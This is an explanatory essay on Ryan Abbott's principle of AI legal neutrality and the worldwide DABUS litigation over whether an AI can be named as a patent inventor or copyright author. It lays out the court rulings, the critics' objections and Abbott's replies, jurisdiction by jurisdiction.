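# Criticisms of Ryan Abbott's case for AI legal neutrality and AI inventors, with his replies

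## What does Abbott argue, and how did DABUS come to test it?

AI legal neutrality is the principle that the law should not discriminate between AI and human behaviour when the task is the same. Ryan Abbott, a physician, patent attorney and law professor at the University of Surrey, proposed it in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), a short book about tax, accidents, intellectual property and crime. The principle is best known for its implications for patents. Abbott holds that an invention made by an AI should qualify for a patent, and that the patent should name the AI as inventor and belong to the AI's owner. Since 2018, he and a group of patent attorneys have tested that claim on behalf of Stephen Thaler, an American AI developer, by naming Thaler's system DABUS as the inventor. They have taken the claim to patent offices and courts around the world, and most courts have rejected it.

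### AI legal neutrality

In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Abbott (2023) defined AI as "an algorithm or machine capable of completing tasks that would otherwise require cognition", regardless of how it was built. In his view, courts have no reason to ask whether a driverless car that negligently hits a pedestrian ran on machine learning or on older, hand-written rules. He criticised the EU's AI Act, then in draft, on similar grounds, because it would ban social scoring by AI although a government office could do the same wrong by scoring every citizen with paper and pencil.

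Abbott argues that existing law departs from neutrality in both directions, and that American tax law favours machines. An employer who replaces a worker with software stops paying wage taxes and can sometimes deduct the software's cost sooner than the wages, so a chatbot that costs slightly more than an employee before tax may cost less after tax. Abbott wants businesses to automate when that makes them more productive, not merely to save tax, and he would shift taxation from labour towards capital.

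Accident law, by contrast, favors people over AI. A human driver usually pays for a crash only if negligent, meaning that a reasonable person would have avoided it. Under strict liability, the manufacturer of a defective product can owe damages even if it wasn't careless. Abbott would apply the negligence test to the AI's driving too, and the manufacturer would pay when the AI failed it. Once AI drives far more safely than people do, he would hold human drivers to the AI's standard, the "reasonable robot" of the title.

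He argues that patent law also puts AI at a disadvantage, because a business may avoid using a more inventive machine if that would mean losing its patent. He is more cautious about criminal law. In the chapter *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, he finds no quick theoretical argument that rules out convicting an AI, but he rejects the idea because it would require radical legal change and could be costly. He prefers modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, perhaps with wider civil liability.

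Despite his role in the DABUS cases, Abbott opposes rights and legal personhood for AI, and his tax proposals would make human workers cheaper relative to software. "AI can behave like a person, but it is not like a person," he writes. Because AI has no interests of its own, he would treat it as a holder of rights only where that helped people, much as the law lets companies own property because this is good for commerce. He also treats neutrality as a default that lawmakers may set aside for good reason. He would favour machines for hazardous mining on safety grounds, even if human miners were more efficient, and he accepts that there may be reasons to keep life-and-death military decisions away from an AI, even one that is better at finding targets.

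### Inventors, owners and authors

A patent gives its owner the right, for a limited time, to stop others from making or selling an invention. In return, the applicant publishes how the invention works. The invention must be new, useful, and involve an inventive step, which American lawyers call non-obviousness. Examiners judge inventive step by asking whether the invention would have been obvious to a "skilled person", an imaginary average worker in the field who knows the existing literature.

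Most countries also require the applicant to name an inventor. In the United States, the inventor is the person who conceived the invention. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), in its *Decision on Petition* (2020) on one of Thaler's applications, describes conception as forming in the mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". Building the invention and making it work, which lawyers call reduction to practice, does not make anyone an inventor. The test varies by country, and some countries look to who caused the invention rather than who conceived it.

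The owner of a patent need not be the inventor. Companies own most patents, because employees' inventions pass to their employers by contract or by operation of law. Entitlement is the legal route by which an applicant who is not the inventor comes to own the right to the patent. The usual routes raise a difficulty for Abbott's claim, because an AI cannot sign a contract or hold a job.

Copyright, which protects works such as books and pictures, has an author where patent law has an inventor. The work must be original, but this is a low bar, with nothing like the inventive step. Authorship is also less closely tied to the individual who did the creating. Under the American doctrine of work made for hire, the employer counts as the author of what an employee creates, so a company can be an author in law. The United Kingdom went further in 1988 with a statute on computer-generated works that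 have no human author, which treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. The US Copyright Office, by contrast, has since at least 1973 had a policy of registering only works with a human author, as Abbott (2020) recounts in material accompanying his *Intervention for the Second Session of the WIPO Conversation*. (WIPO is the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency.)

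### The argument for AI inventors

Abbott begins with a claim of fact. A person can become an inventor by identifying a problem, by finding a technical solution to it or by recognising what a solution is good for, and certain AI systems, he told the senators, can now do some or all of this work. His testimony proposed four definitions:

- An *AI invention* is any invention that someone or something conceives or reduces to practice using AI.
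- An *AI-generated invention* is one that an AI "functionally conceived" in circumstances where no person "traditionally qualifies as an inventor".
- An *AI/human-generated invention* is one that an AI and a person functionally invent together.
- An *AI-assisted invention* is one where the AI helps with reduction to practice. Other lawyers use this term more broadly, for any invention made with AI in which at least one person still qualifies as an inventor.

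The word "functionally" matters because Abbott's argument does not require an AI to think as people do. In an interview for WIPO's podcast episode *Intellectual Property and Artificial Intelligence*, he said that society wants the new antibody, and that it would make no difference to him whether it came from a computer or a room full of monkeys on typewriters.

Abbott accepts that most inventions involving AI still have a human inventor. A programmer may qualify by designing a system for one specific problem or by selecting its training data with skill. A user may qualify by framing the problem inventively, and so may someone who has to pick the one good answer out of many. An invention is AI-generated when nobody has done any of this. In that case, the programmers built a general problem-solver without knowing what others would ask of it, the user posed a familiar problem, and the value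 of the answer was obvious. Abbott compares the programmers to an inventor's teachers and parents, whom nobody lists on the patent. Telling another person to solve a problem does not usually make someone an inventor either. Some critics reply that a human always sets the AI going. Abbott agrees, but says in IPWatchdog's *Professor Ryan Abbott on Why Patent Law Should Recognize AI Inventors* that being a cause of an invention is not the same as performing "the traditional act of invention".

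Abbott's main real-world example comes from Siemens, the German engineering company. At a WIPO meeting in 2019, its chief intellectual property counsel described an AI that optimised industrial components. As Abbott retells it, the engineers gave the system publicly available information and a well-known goal, and it returned a design that was obviously valuable. Siemens wanted a patent, but none of the people involved would sign as inventor, because they felt they had done nothing inventive and it would be wrong to take the credit. They also had a legal reason to be careful, since in the United States deliberately naming the wrong inventor can make a patent unenforceable and expose the applicant to criminal penalties. Siemens did not file, so it had no patent to stop competitors from copying the part once it went on sale.

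Abbott argues that patents exist to benefit society by encouraging people to invent, to disclose what they would otherwise keep secret, and to bring new products to market. An AI does not respond to these incentives, but the people who build, buy and run it do. If they cannot patent what the AI produces, they have less reason to develop inventive systems and more reason to hide the results or the AI's part in them. The loss could be large in medicine, where the most expensive stage is usually the clinical trials that follow a discovery, which a company may not fund without some protection from copying. Abbott also cites a sentence that Congress added to the US Patent Act in 1952, which provides that the manner in which an invention was made shall not negate its patentability. He reads this as a reason to judge the invention and not the process behind it.

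None of this requires the patent to name the AI. The law could treat the user as the inventor by a legal fiction, or allow a patent with no inventor, and Abbott would prefer either to refusing the patent. He thinks naming the AI is better because it tells the public how the invention came about and keeps people from claiming credit for work they did not do. He says that if he owned an AI that invented 10,000 drugs and listed himself as the inventor each time, he would become the most prolific pharmaceutical researcher in history for having told a machine to solve a problem. This would harm human inventors, whose own title would mean less, though it would do the AI no injustice. Abbott thinks such mislabelling is already common. People who believed their machines had invented something in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s told him their lawyers had advised them to put down their own names.

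The patent would go to the AI's owner by default. Abbott relies on accession, an old rule of property law by which the owner of a tree owns its fruit and the owner of a cow owns its calf. Someone who owns a 3D printer owns the beverage container it prints, and he sees no reason why someone who owns an AI should not own the container design it produces. If the owner, the programmer and the user are different parties, they could agree on another arrangement.

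Abbott expects patents to become harder to get under his scheme. He argues that as researchers come to rely on AI, the skilled person in the test for inventive step should become a worker equipped with AI, and later, in fields where AI does most of the inventing, an inventive AI. More things would then count as obvious, and human inventors would have to meet the higher standard too. In the extreme case, everything may be obvious to a superintelligent machine and patents would end. Abbott is content with that outcome because innovation would by then cost very little, though drug trials might still need some other form of protection.

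### DABUS and the test cases

Abbott had been writing about inventive machines since at least 2016, but no court had ruled on whether an invention without a human inventor could be patented. The Artificial Inventor Project, his pro bono programme of test cases, aimed to get an answer and start a public discussion. The cases used the output of DABUS ("Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience"), which Thaler built at his Missouri company, Imagination Engines.

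DABUS consists of artificial neural networks, programs made up of simple connected units whose connection strengths change with training. Thaler's patent filings, which the law firm Oblon quotes in *Creation vs. Conception*, describe two parts. The first is a network composed of many smaller ones, trained on general information from various fields. Disturbances in its connections produce candidate ideas by combining what it has learned in new ways. The second part, a "critic" network, monitors these ideas. According to the University of Surrey's announcement, *World first patent applications filed for inventions generated solely by artificial intelligence* (Butler, 2019), the critic detects the important consequences of an idea and reinforces the ideas it predicts to be novel and salient.

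Imagination Engines, however, says on its website that the separate generator and critic belong to an older design of Thaler's, the Creativity Machine, and that DABUS merges the two functions. DABUS starts as many separate networks, each holding related memories. Controlled noise makes them connect and disconnect. A chain of connected networks represents a concept, and further networks attach to the chain as the concept's expected consequences. When a chain reaches a network that represents a very good or very bad outcome, the system releases a simulated reward or penalty, which strengthens or weakens the whole chain.

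The company illustrates the difference with a toothbrush. In 1996 a Creativity Machine improved an existing tool by varying the number, angle and stiffness of the bristles. The company suggests that DABUS would have started from hog whiskers and a bamboo stalk and arrived at the prevention of tooth decay. Both descriptions of DABUS come from Thaler's side, and how far it worked without him is disputed.

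Thaler credits DABUS with two inventions. One is a food and drink container whose wall has a fractal profile, a pattern of pits and bulges that repeats at different scales. The shape lets containers lock together, improves grip and speeds heat transfer. The other is a light that flashes about four times a second in an irregular, fractal rhythm, intended to attract attention during emergencies such as search and rescue. In the American application for the light, Thaler stated that he had not created DABUS to solve any particular problem or trained it on data specific to the invention, and that the machine, rather than a person, had recognised the idea's novelty and importance.

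The team filed first in the United Kingdom, in 2018, because the patent office there can examine the substance of an application before it asks about the inventor, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Patent* page. The team waited to name DABUS as the inventor until the examiners had given their preliminary view that both inventions were new, inventive and useful. Abbott has said that he could have named himself at that point and nobody would have questioned it.

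In 2019 the team combined the two inventions in a single international application, which it then used to file in 18 jurisdictions. The American form, dated 29 July 2019, had no field for a machine inventor. It listed the inventor's first name as "[DABUS]" and the family name as "(Invention generated by artificial intelligence)". Thaler then transferred the rights from DABUS to himself in a document he signed for both parties.

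Thaler made a parallel copyright claim for a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. His application to the US Copyright Office listed the "Creativity Machine" as the author and Thaler as the claimant, on the ground of "ownership of the machine". The Copyright Review Board's letter, which The Volokh Conspiracy quotes in *No Copyright in AI-Created Works, Says Copyright Office*, dates the application to 3 November 2018, although LexBlog gives May 2019. Thaler told the office that an algorithm had created the picture autonomously, and asked to register it as a work made for hire, with himself in the employer's place. Abbott represented him in this case too. In a 2025 *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Abbott asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether an AI system's output can have copyright when no person has made a direct, traditional contribution as its author.

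## Must an inventor or an author be a human being?

Nearly every court that has ruled on Thaler's applications has held that an inventor or author must be human. American judges relied on the wording of the statutes, and the UK Supreme Court also held that a machine has no rights to pass to its owner. Some scholars argue instead that inventing and authoring are human acts by nature. A legislature could meet the courts' objections by changing a definition or giving a machine's owner the rights in its output, but it could not make a machine an author if the idea itself makes no sense. In the leading American and British patent cases, the courts took Thaler's account of what DABUS had done as true and decided only its legal consequences.

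### The wording of the statutes

Since 2011 the US Patent Act has defined an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter of the invention, but it does not define "individual". In *Thaler v. Vidal*, Judge Stark (2022) held for the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears American patent cases, that the word means a human being. He relied on *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority*, a 2012 case in which the Supreme Court held that "individual" in a statute refers to a human unless something indicates that Congress intended otherwise. A federal law on the meaning of words in statutes supports this reading, because it provides that "person" and "whoever" cover companies "as well as individuals", which implies that an individual is not a company.

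Stark found that other parts of the Patent Act also indicated that Congress had not meant anything wider. The Act refers to an inventor as "himself or herself", never as "itself". It also requires inventors to swear that they believe themselves to be the original inventor. Nothing in the record showed that DABUS could believe anything, and Thaler had submitted the statement on its behalf. Earlier Federal Circuit decisions had already ruled out companies and states as inventors.

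In *Plaintiff-Appellant Stephen Thaler's Reply Brief*, Abbott (2022) argued that the meaning of "individual" depends on its context, here a law meant to encourage innovation. He noted that *Mohamad* itself left Congress free to use the word more broadly. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court had read it to include corporations because the narrow reading would have produced an absurd result. As for the oath, the Act lets a legal representative apply on behalf of an inventor who has died or lacks legal capacity. Abbott also cited *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), in which the Supreme Court refused to exclude inventions from patent protection merely because Congress had not foreseen them.

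Abbott's point about the oath is good. If the law lets someone else sign for an inventor who cannot, being unable to sign does not disqualify an inventor. *Clinton* shows that "individual" can be read broadly, but there the Court read it to include companies, which patent law already excludes as inventors. *Chakrabarty* concerned what people may patent and has little bearing on who counts as the inventor. *Mohamad* requires some sign that Congress intended a wider meaning, and none of these arguments provides one.

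Abbott's best textual argument rested on the 1952 sentence in section 103 of the Act about the manner in which an invention was made. He complained that the patent office had not even tried to answer it. Stark answered that section 103 deals with obviousness, and that Congress added the sentence to make clear that an invention can come from routine experiment and needs no "flash of creative genius". The sentence does not override a provision that specifically defines the inventor. The result is still awkward, since the same container would be patentable if a person had devised it, but a court has good reason to prefer the specific definition.

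Abbott also urged the court to avoid a reading that might conflict with the Constitution's clause on promoting "the progress of science and useful arts". Stark replied that this clause gives Congress a power to grant patents, which Congress used by passing the Act. He called the policy arguments for protecting AI-generated inventions "speculative", and he left open whether people could patent inventions they had made with an AI's help.

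The Copyright Act does not define "author", so the judges in the copyright case had to draw the meaning from the statute as a whole. The D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, lists provisions that make sense only if authors are human:

- Copyright belongs to the author from the moment of creation, so the author must be able to own property.
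- It usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.
- When an author dies, certain rights go to the widow, widower, children or grandchildren.
- A transfer of copyright requires the owner's signature.
- Unpublished works have protection whatever the author's nationality or domicile.
- Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions into one work.

The court observed that if "machine" replaced "author" throughout the Act, the Act would refer to a machine's widow. Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools. The court also inferred that Congress adopted the Copyright Office's existing requirement of a human author when it passed the current Act in 1976.

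The judges conceded that no single item on the list is essential, since an author need not have children or a conventional signature, but they relied on the provisions taken together. Thaler's side offered a dictionary definition of an author as "one that originates or creates something", and pointed out that companies can already be authors of works made for hire. The court replied that under the Act an employer is only "considered the author", a phrase that gives the employer the authorship of something a human originally made. Corporate authorship shows that Congress can attach authorship to something other than a human being, but not that it has done so for machines.

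The ruling leaves some questions open. Thaler also argued that he was the author himself, because he had made and used the Creativity Machine, but the court found that he had given up this argument by not raising it before the Copyright Office. The judges said people may hold copyright in works they make with AI, and they declined to decide whether the Constitution requires a human author.

### Reading by purpose in Australia and New Zealand

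Australia was a better place than the United States to test Abbott's claim that courts should read patent statutes by their purpose. Its Patents Act, unlike the British one, does not define "inventor", as IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023) points out. In 2021 Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia accepted the argument. He found that nothing in the Act excluded an AI, and asked, "Why cannot our own creations also create?" He held that an AI could be an inventor, though it could neither apply for a patent nor own one. He considered this consistent with current technology, with the Act and with promoting innovation. He also thought Thaler, as the owner of DABUS, had the clearest claim to the patent.

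In 2022 a larger bench of the same court, the Full Court, reversed him. *Impossibility of Artificial Inventors*, a critical article by Matt Blaszczyk, a research fellow at the University of Michigan Law School, quotes the main steps of its reasoning. The Full Court identified the inventor as the person responsible for the "inventive concept". It held that the law on who may receive a patent presupposes an invention "arising from the mind of a natural person or persons", and that the grant rewards their ingenuity. On 11 November 2022 the High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal.

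Both courts could claim to follow the Act's purpose. Beach looked to its general aim of encouraging innovation, while the Full Court looked to the purpose of the rules on entitlement. The general aim is a weak guide to who may be an inventor, because a legislature can encourage innovation by restricting patents as well as by extending them. Beach's judgment shows that a careful judge can read an undefined "inventor" as Abbott does. Even so, Blaszczyk notes that commentators sympathetic to AI inventors had expected Australia to need new legislation.

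The same difficulty arose in New Zealand, where the Patents Act dates only from 2013. Thaler's lawyer, Clive Elliott, argues that Parliament already knew about AI by then and chose not to exclude it, according to RNZ's *Can artificial intelligence legally be an inventor?*. In *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2023), Justice Palmer of the High Court drew the opposite inference and sided with the patent office. He reasoned that if legislators had wanted to allow patents for inventions devised solely by non-humans, they would have said so explicitly.

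### What a machine cannot own or pass on

Suppose a court did accept DABUS as an inventor. Thaler would still need to explain how he came to own the right to the patent. Lord Kitchin (2023), in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks*, worked through this question for a unanimous UK Supreme Court. Under the Patents Act 1977, a patent may go to people or companies in three groups, "and to no other person":

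- the inventor, whom the Act defines as "the actual deviser of the invention";
- anyone who was entitled to the invention in preference to the inventor at the moment it was made, by a rule of law or an earlier agreement, as an employer usually is;
- anyone who has since taken over the rights of someone in either group.

All of these routes start with an inventor, who must be a human being. Thaler said he wasn't the inventor. He did not employ DABUS and could not have a contract with it. He also could not take over its rights, because a machine has no legal personality. The patent office's hearing officer had already found in 2019 that DABUS had no rights to transfer and no power to transfer them.

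Abbott and his colleagues' remaining argument was that accession, the rule that gives a cow's owner the calf, is a "rule of law" that placed DABUS's owner in the second group. Kitchin rejected this for two reasons. The argument assumed that DABUS could be an inventor, when "the invention" in the Act means something a person devised. It also treated an invention as a physical object. Accession applies when one piece of tangible property produces another, but DABUS was supposed to have produced ideas for new devices and descriptions of how to make them. Thaler wanted the right to apply for a patent, but that right comes from the Act, which does not give it to someone merely for owning a machine.

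Abbott's side answers the point about tangible property with examples of intangible things that belong to the owner of whatever produced them. The Artificial Inventor Project cites bitcoin from a mining computer and the goodwill of a business. Abbott has also argued that Thaler owned the two inventions as trade secrets before he filed. Even if he did, the difficulty under British law remains, because owning a secret does not place someone in any of the three groups.

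Thaler came closest to success in the UK on a procedural point. In the Court of Appeal in 2021, Lord Justice Birss agreed that a machine cannot be an inventor, but he would have let the applications go ahead. The Act requires applicants to say who they believe the inventor is and how they derive their own right to the patent. Birss reasoned that Thaler had done both honestly and that the patent office had no duty to check whether he was right. The Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys supported this view before the Supreme Court. Kitchin accepted that the office should not investigate plausible statements, but held that it could reject one that was legally impossible on its face.

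Another judge in the Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing, wrote that if machines' inventions are to receive patents, "the 1977 Act will have to be amended". Kitchin quoted her with approval and said the case did not concern whether such inventions should be patentable. He added that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

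Because of the ownership problem, critics often suppose that Abbott wants to make machines legal persons. Blaszczyk describes the DABUS case as an argument for the rights of artificial "persons". He finds it ironic to recognise a machine as a person and then make it work unpaid for its owner. Thaler has invited this criticism by describing DABUS as sentient and as "a new species here on Earth". But Abbott opposes personhood for AI, and the Artificial Inventor Project states that DABUS has no rights.

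Abbott's reply answers the objection about personhood. In his scheme, the inventor's name records where the invention came from, and accession gives the patent directly to the machine's owner. Copyright law has separated authorship from ownership before. As the D.C. Circuit acknowledged, nineteenth-century American law treated married women as authors even where it barred them from owning their copyrights. But if the machine never has any rights, the owner's claim depends entirely on accession, which the UK Supreme Court rejected, or on some new rule. A legislature could supply that rule with one sentence giving the patent to the AI's owner, much as the UK's 1988 copyright statute chose an author for computer-generated works. That possibility supports Abbott's argument for reform, though it could not win his case in court.

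### Inventing as an act of the mind

Blaszczyk argues that artificial inventors conflict with both the idea of a patent and the wording of the statutes. American courts call conception the "touchstone of inventorship" and treat it as a mental act, complete only when a person of ordinary skill could put the idea into practice without extensive research. In his view, this doctrine does not allow "constructive" conception, meaning something the law would treat as equivalent to conception, and so it does not allow Abbott's functional version.

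Blaszczyk also argues that patents are justified as a bargain between an inventor and society, and that a machine belongs to no society and needs no reward. He adds that the individual inventor gives the patent monopoly its moral appeal. He admits that the lone genius is largely a myth, since most inventions come from groups, but he thinks that abandoning the myth has a drawback. He quotes the scholar Graham Dutfield, who warned that a dehumanised patent system would become "nothing more than a business monopoly in the eyes of the public".

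In *The Death of the AI Author* (2021), Carys Craig, a Canadian copyright scholar, and Ian Kerr make the more radical claim that calling an AI an author is a category mistake that no improvement in the technology could correct. They see authorship as a way for people to communicate and form relationships with one another, so a machine that produces fluent text or attractive pictures is still not doing what authors do. They also object to the idea that the machine creates alone. AI outputs, in a phrase that Blaszczyk quotes, often represent the work of "several villages of humans".

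Abbott's general reply is that the law should judge what a system does and produces, whatever happens inside it. Existing practice gives him some support. Courts cannot observe a mental act, so they require an inventor to prove conception with corroborating evidence, preferably a record from the time, and a machine can leave such a record too. But American law still defines conception as a mental act, and the record is only evidence of it, so treating the record as sufficient would change the law. Stark said that the Federal Circuit had no need to consider "metaphysical matters", so its ruling neither adopts nor refutes the view that only minds can invent.

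Abbott can answer the argument about the bargain more directly, since he intends the reward to go to the people behind the machine. The D.C. Circuit considered a similar argument about copyright and replied that these people still have an incentive, because they can claim rights in what they make with AI's help. Which side is right depends on how often an AI produces something valuable without any person contributing enough to qualify as its inventor or author. Abbott's objection to people taking credit for a machine's work also answers the worry about moral appeal.

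The "impossibility" in Blaszczyk's title applies only to current law. He accepts that there is no "heavens-given reason" to keep robots off the list of inventors and that a sovereign act could add them, though he sees no good reason for one.

Craig and Kerr do not concede this, and Abbott's reply does not answer their objection. If the point of authorship is communication between people, a picture that no person made lacks what matters, even if it is identical to one that a person made and however much the public enjoys it. Their objection is much less damaging to the case for AI inventors, because an invention can be useful without communicating anything from its inventor. A container that is easier to grip is equally useful whoever or whatever devised it.

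### Where the claim stands

South Africa granted the first patent naming DABUS as inventor in 2021. Its patent office checks the formalities of an application but not whether the invention is new or inventive. The Artificial Inventor Project points out that inventorship is one of those formalities, so the office did accept the form naming DABUS. The grant was a success for Abbott but is a weak precedent, because the office gave no reasoned ruling on what "inventor" means. Stark gave it no weight because the South African office was not interpreting American law.

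The US Supreme Court has twice declined to hear Thaler's appeals. It refused the patent case on 24 April 2023 and, according to Mills (2026) in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*, the copyright case on 2 March 2026. Such a refusal leaves the lower court's decision in place without endorsing its reasoning. In another copyright case, in India, the Delhi High Court has issued notice on Thaler's appeal over an artwork he attributes to DABUS (Thyagarajan, *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author*).

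The table covers the patent applications. For pending cases, it gives their status on 6 March 2026, when the Artificial Inventor Project updated its list.

| Jurisdiction | Position on DABUS as inventor |
|---|---|
| South Africa | Patent granted in 2021, without substantive examination |
| United States | Refused; Federal Circuit ruling in 2022; Supreme Court declined review in 2023 |
| United Kingdom | Refused; Supreme Court ruling in December 2023 |
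| Australia | Accepted in 2021; reversed in 2022; High Court refused a further appeal |
| European Patent Office | Refused; appeal dismissed in December 2021 |
| Germany and Switzerland | Courts require a human inventor, but let the applications proceed on a broader view of who qualifies |
| Canada | Refused by the Commissioner of Patents; appeal pending |
| New Zealand | Refused; High Court upheld the refusal in March 2023; Court of Appeal hearing set for 24 February 2026; appeal listed as pending |
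| Brazil, China and South Korea | Refused; appeals pending |
| Israel, Japan, Saudi Arabia and Taiwan | Refused, with no further appeal possible |
| India and Singapore | Applications pending |

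## Did DABUS invent anything on its own, and does Abbott's argument need it to have?

The courts in the leading cases assumed Thaler's account was true, so none of them tested whether DABUS had devised the container or the light without human help. There are good reasons to doubt it, and in 2026 India's patent office found the container obvious in any case. Abbott's legal question does not depend on whether DABUS invented anything, since a court can answer it on assumed facts. His policy argument does require that AI systems make inventions without human help, but newer systems are better evidence of this than DABUS.

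### The facts the courts assumed

Thaler filed much the same account of DABUS's independence with his British applications as in the United States. The patent office had no power to check whether it was true. Lord Kitchin noted that whether DABUS had really created the inventions "has therefore never been investigated", in a passage reproduced in the High Court's *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025). His words in IPwars show that he also had to assume the ideas were new and non-obvious.

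In Australia, the parties agreed that the invention was the output of a process carried out by DABUS, according to the summary at the start of the Federal Court's *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022). The legal journal LSJ reports that the appeal was based on six agreed facts, and that the Commissioner complained that Justice Beach's findings went beyond the evidence.

Agreeing on the facts made sense in a test case because it left the judges only the law to decide. It also means that nobody can cite these rulings, including Beach's favourable one, as proof that a machine invented something.

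### Thaler's part in the work

Thaler's own statements allow for a human contribution. According to the later filings, he "owns DABUS, built DABUS, trained DABUS, and used DABUS". In IPWatchdog's 2023 interview *AI Inventorship*, he said that the system had "no training data per se", but then described it absorbing patterns from its surroundings as memories. One reader objected in the comments that such a pattern is an input. Thaler also said that people occasionally correct DABUS "as would a parent", and can later question it for ideas that serve a specific goal. He could not say when DABUS had arrived at any particular concept.

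Correcting a system influences what it learns, and searching its stored ideas for a useful one may be the kind of selection that Abbott himself says can make a person an inventor. Thaler's filings deny that this happened with the container and the light. A detailed record of the process might settle the question, but the courts had no reason to ask for one.

Thaler's claims about sentience make his account harder to trust. He told IPWatchdog that DABUS had "contemplated its universe", driven by "its own subjective feelings". The mechanism he describes strengthens some chains of networks and weakens others, which doesn't show that the system feels anything. Abbott doesn't need the claim, because his test depends on what a system does, not what it experiences.

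Daria Kim, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, argues more broadly in *'AI-Generated Inventions'* (2020) that the phrase in its title misdescribes how AI systems work. Neural networks and evolutionary algorithms need detailed instructions for deriving outputs from inputs. She argues that any line between human and machine ingenuity is artificial as long as humans write those instructions.

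She and three colleagues applied this argument to Beach's judgment in *Artificial Intelligence Systems as Inventors?* (Kim, Drexl and colleagues, 2021). They distinguish automation, in which a device carries out a process without human help, from autonomy, which implies that the device determines its own course. They point out that Beach called DABUS "semi-autonomous" without explaining the term, and that he relied on legal scholarship for his view of the technology. He also cited a European Commission report, although according to that report fully autonomous invention by AI did not exist. They quote the patent scholar Joseph Straus, who found that Thaler's facts did not seem to support his claim.

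The criticism of Beach is convincing, but Kim's general argument goes too far. If writing a general learning method made someone an inventor, its programmers would share the credit for everything that anyone later produced with it. Abbott's distinction between causing an invention and conceiving it handles this better. Kim and her colleagues also made the practical objection that most uses of AI required careful human adjustment to the problem. This objection was stronger in 2021 than it is now, when one general-purpose model can work on many problems from plain-language instructions. It is still a fair reason to want evidence about DABUS, which dates from 2018 or earlier.

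Whether the container was inventive is also disputed. India's patent office refused the application in April 2026, as Patel (2026) reported in *Stephen Thaler's AI-generated patent application rejected by Indian Patent Office*. The office held that an inventor must be able to hold and transfer rights, and that owning an AI system, its code or its hardware does not make anyone an inventor. It also found the container obvious given earlier designs and common knowledge in the field, according to *India's Patent Office Rejects AI as Inventor in Landmark DABUS Decision* (2026), a summary by the European Commission's IP Helpdesk.

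The British examiners had taken the opposite view, and The Artificial Inventor Project says that a patent would ordinarily have followed. India's finding does not cover the light, and it does not show that the British examiners were wrong, because patent offices often disagree about inventive step. But the British view was only preliminary, and many other offices never reached the question because they stopped at the inventor's name.

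### Naming Thaler instead

As the courts rejected DABUS as the inventor, Thaler's lawyers tried naming Thaler himself instead. This worked in Germany and Switzerland but failed in England and at the European Patent Office (EPO), mostly because of what he had written alongside his name.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in June 2024 that only a human can be an inventor, but that the human's contribution need only have "substantially influenced the overall success," according to Germany's summary for WIPO. Mondaq reports that the court reasoned that no existing system searches for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence. The court accepted a form that named Thaler as the inventor and added that he had prompted, or caused, DABUS to generate the invention. It rejected a form that named him but said that DABUS had created the invention, because that statement cast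 doubt on whether he was the inventor.

Thaler dislikes the word "prompted". "DABUS is not a prompting system," he told the trade magazine R&D World in 2026, and he complained that nobody had asked him whether the statement was correct. Part of the problem is that "prompted" translates the German verb *veranlassen*, which means to cause or induce and does not imply typing a request to a chatbot. His own lawyers later submitted the same German sentence to the EPO.

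The Swiss Federal Administrative Court reached a similar result in June 2025. It refused to register DABUS as the inventor or to allow an application with no inventor, but it ordered the patent office to resume examination with Thaler named as the inventor. A person qualifies as the inventor by contributing substantially to the AI's processing of data, recognising the result as a patentable invention and applying for the patent, according to the court's *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025). The court found that Thaler had helped to provide data and train DABUS, and had recognised that its output was an invention. In Britain, however, Thaler had said that the machine, not a person, recognised the invention's novelty.

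In England, Thaler named himself rather than DABUS as the inventor in a divisional application two days after losing in the Supreme Court in December 2023. A divisional application is split off from an earlier one and can keep its filing date. The attached statement still said that DABUS had conceived the invention and that he was "not an inventor under traditional criteria". He explained that he had changed his understanding of the law but not his beliefs about the facts.

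Michael Tappin, a deputy judge of the High Court, rejected this in September 2025. He said the Supreme Court had confirmed that a machine cannot be an inventor but had not changed what makes a person an inventor. Thaler had identified DABUS as the deviser in his own statement, so the claim that Thaler was the inventor was "obviously defective". Abbott, who argued this part of the case in person, suggested that someone might qualify by training or designing the system, by causing it to produce the invention, by owning it, or by being the first person to appreciate its output. Tappin left that question open, and the Court of Appeal refused to hear a further appeal.

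The EPO had seemed to invite the same approach. Its Legal Board of Appeal said when it rejected DABUS in 2021 that it knew of no case law preventing an AI's user or owner from naming himself as inventor. In February 2026, the Boards of Appeal's *T 0528/25* confirmed that an invention developed with AI can have a human inventor, since using the machine always takes some human input. But Thaler's form named him as inventor, while an attachment said DABUS had conceived the invention. The board found the two contradictory, even in a version that said he had "caused" DABUS to conceive it. In January 2026, he offered a plain form with only his name on it. The board refused to consider it because he could have filed it earlier, and the examiners had twice invited him to submit a new request.

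### Does a human name solve the problem?

For an applicant who mainly wants a patent, the German and Swiss approach removes most of the difficulty. Abbott would rather have a patent that names the user than no patent. Both applications still have to pass examination, but the machine's role no longer prevents a grant.

Naming Thaler as the inventor does not solve the problem of inaccurate credit. Daria Kim, who had already written about the "paradox" of letting Thaler name himself after he insisted he was not the inventor, argues that the German court adopted a rule under which "any human would do". In *The Illusory Standard of Significant Human Contribution to AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), she warns that trivial involvement could then count as inventing, especially where nobody is likely to contest the claim. Abbott shares this worry, though he and Kim disagree about what machines can do.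 Thaler's name is legally accurate if the law defines an inventor as the person whose use of a machine led to the invention, but most people who read a patent will take "inventor" to mean the person who thought of the idea.

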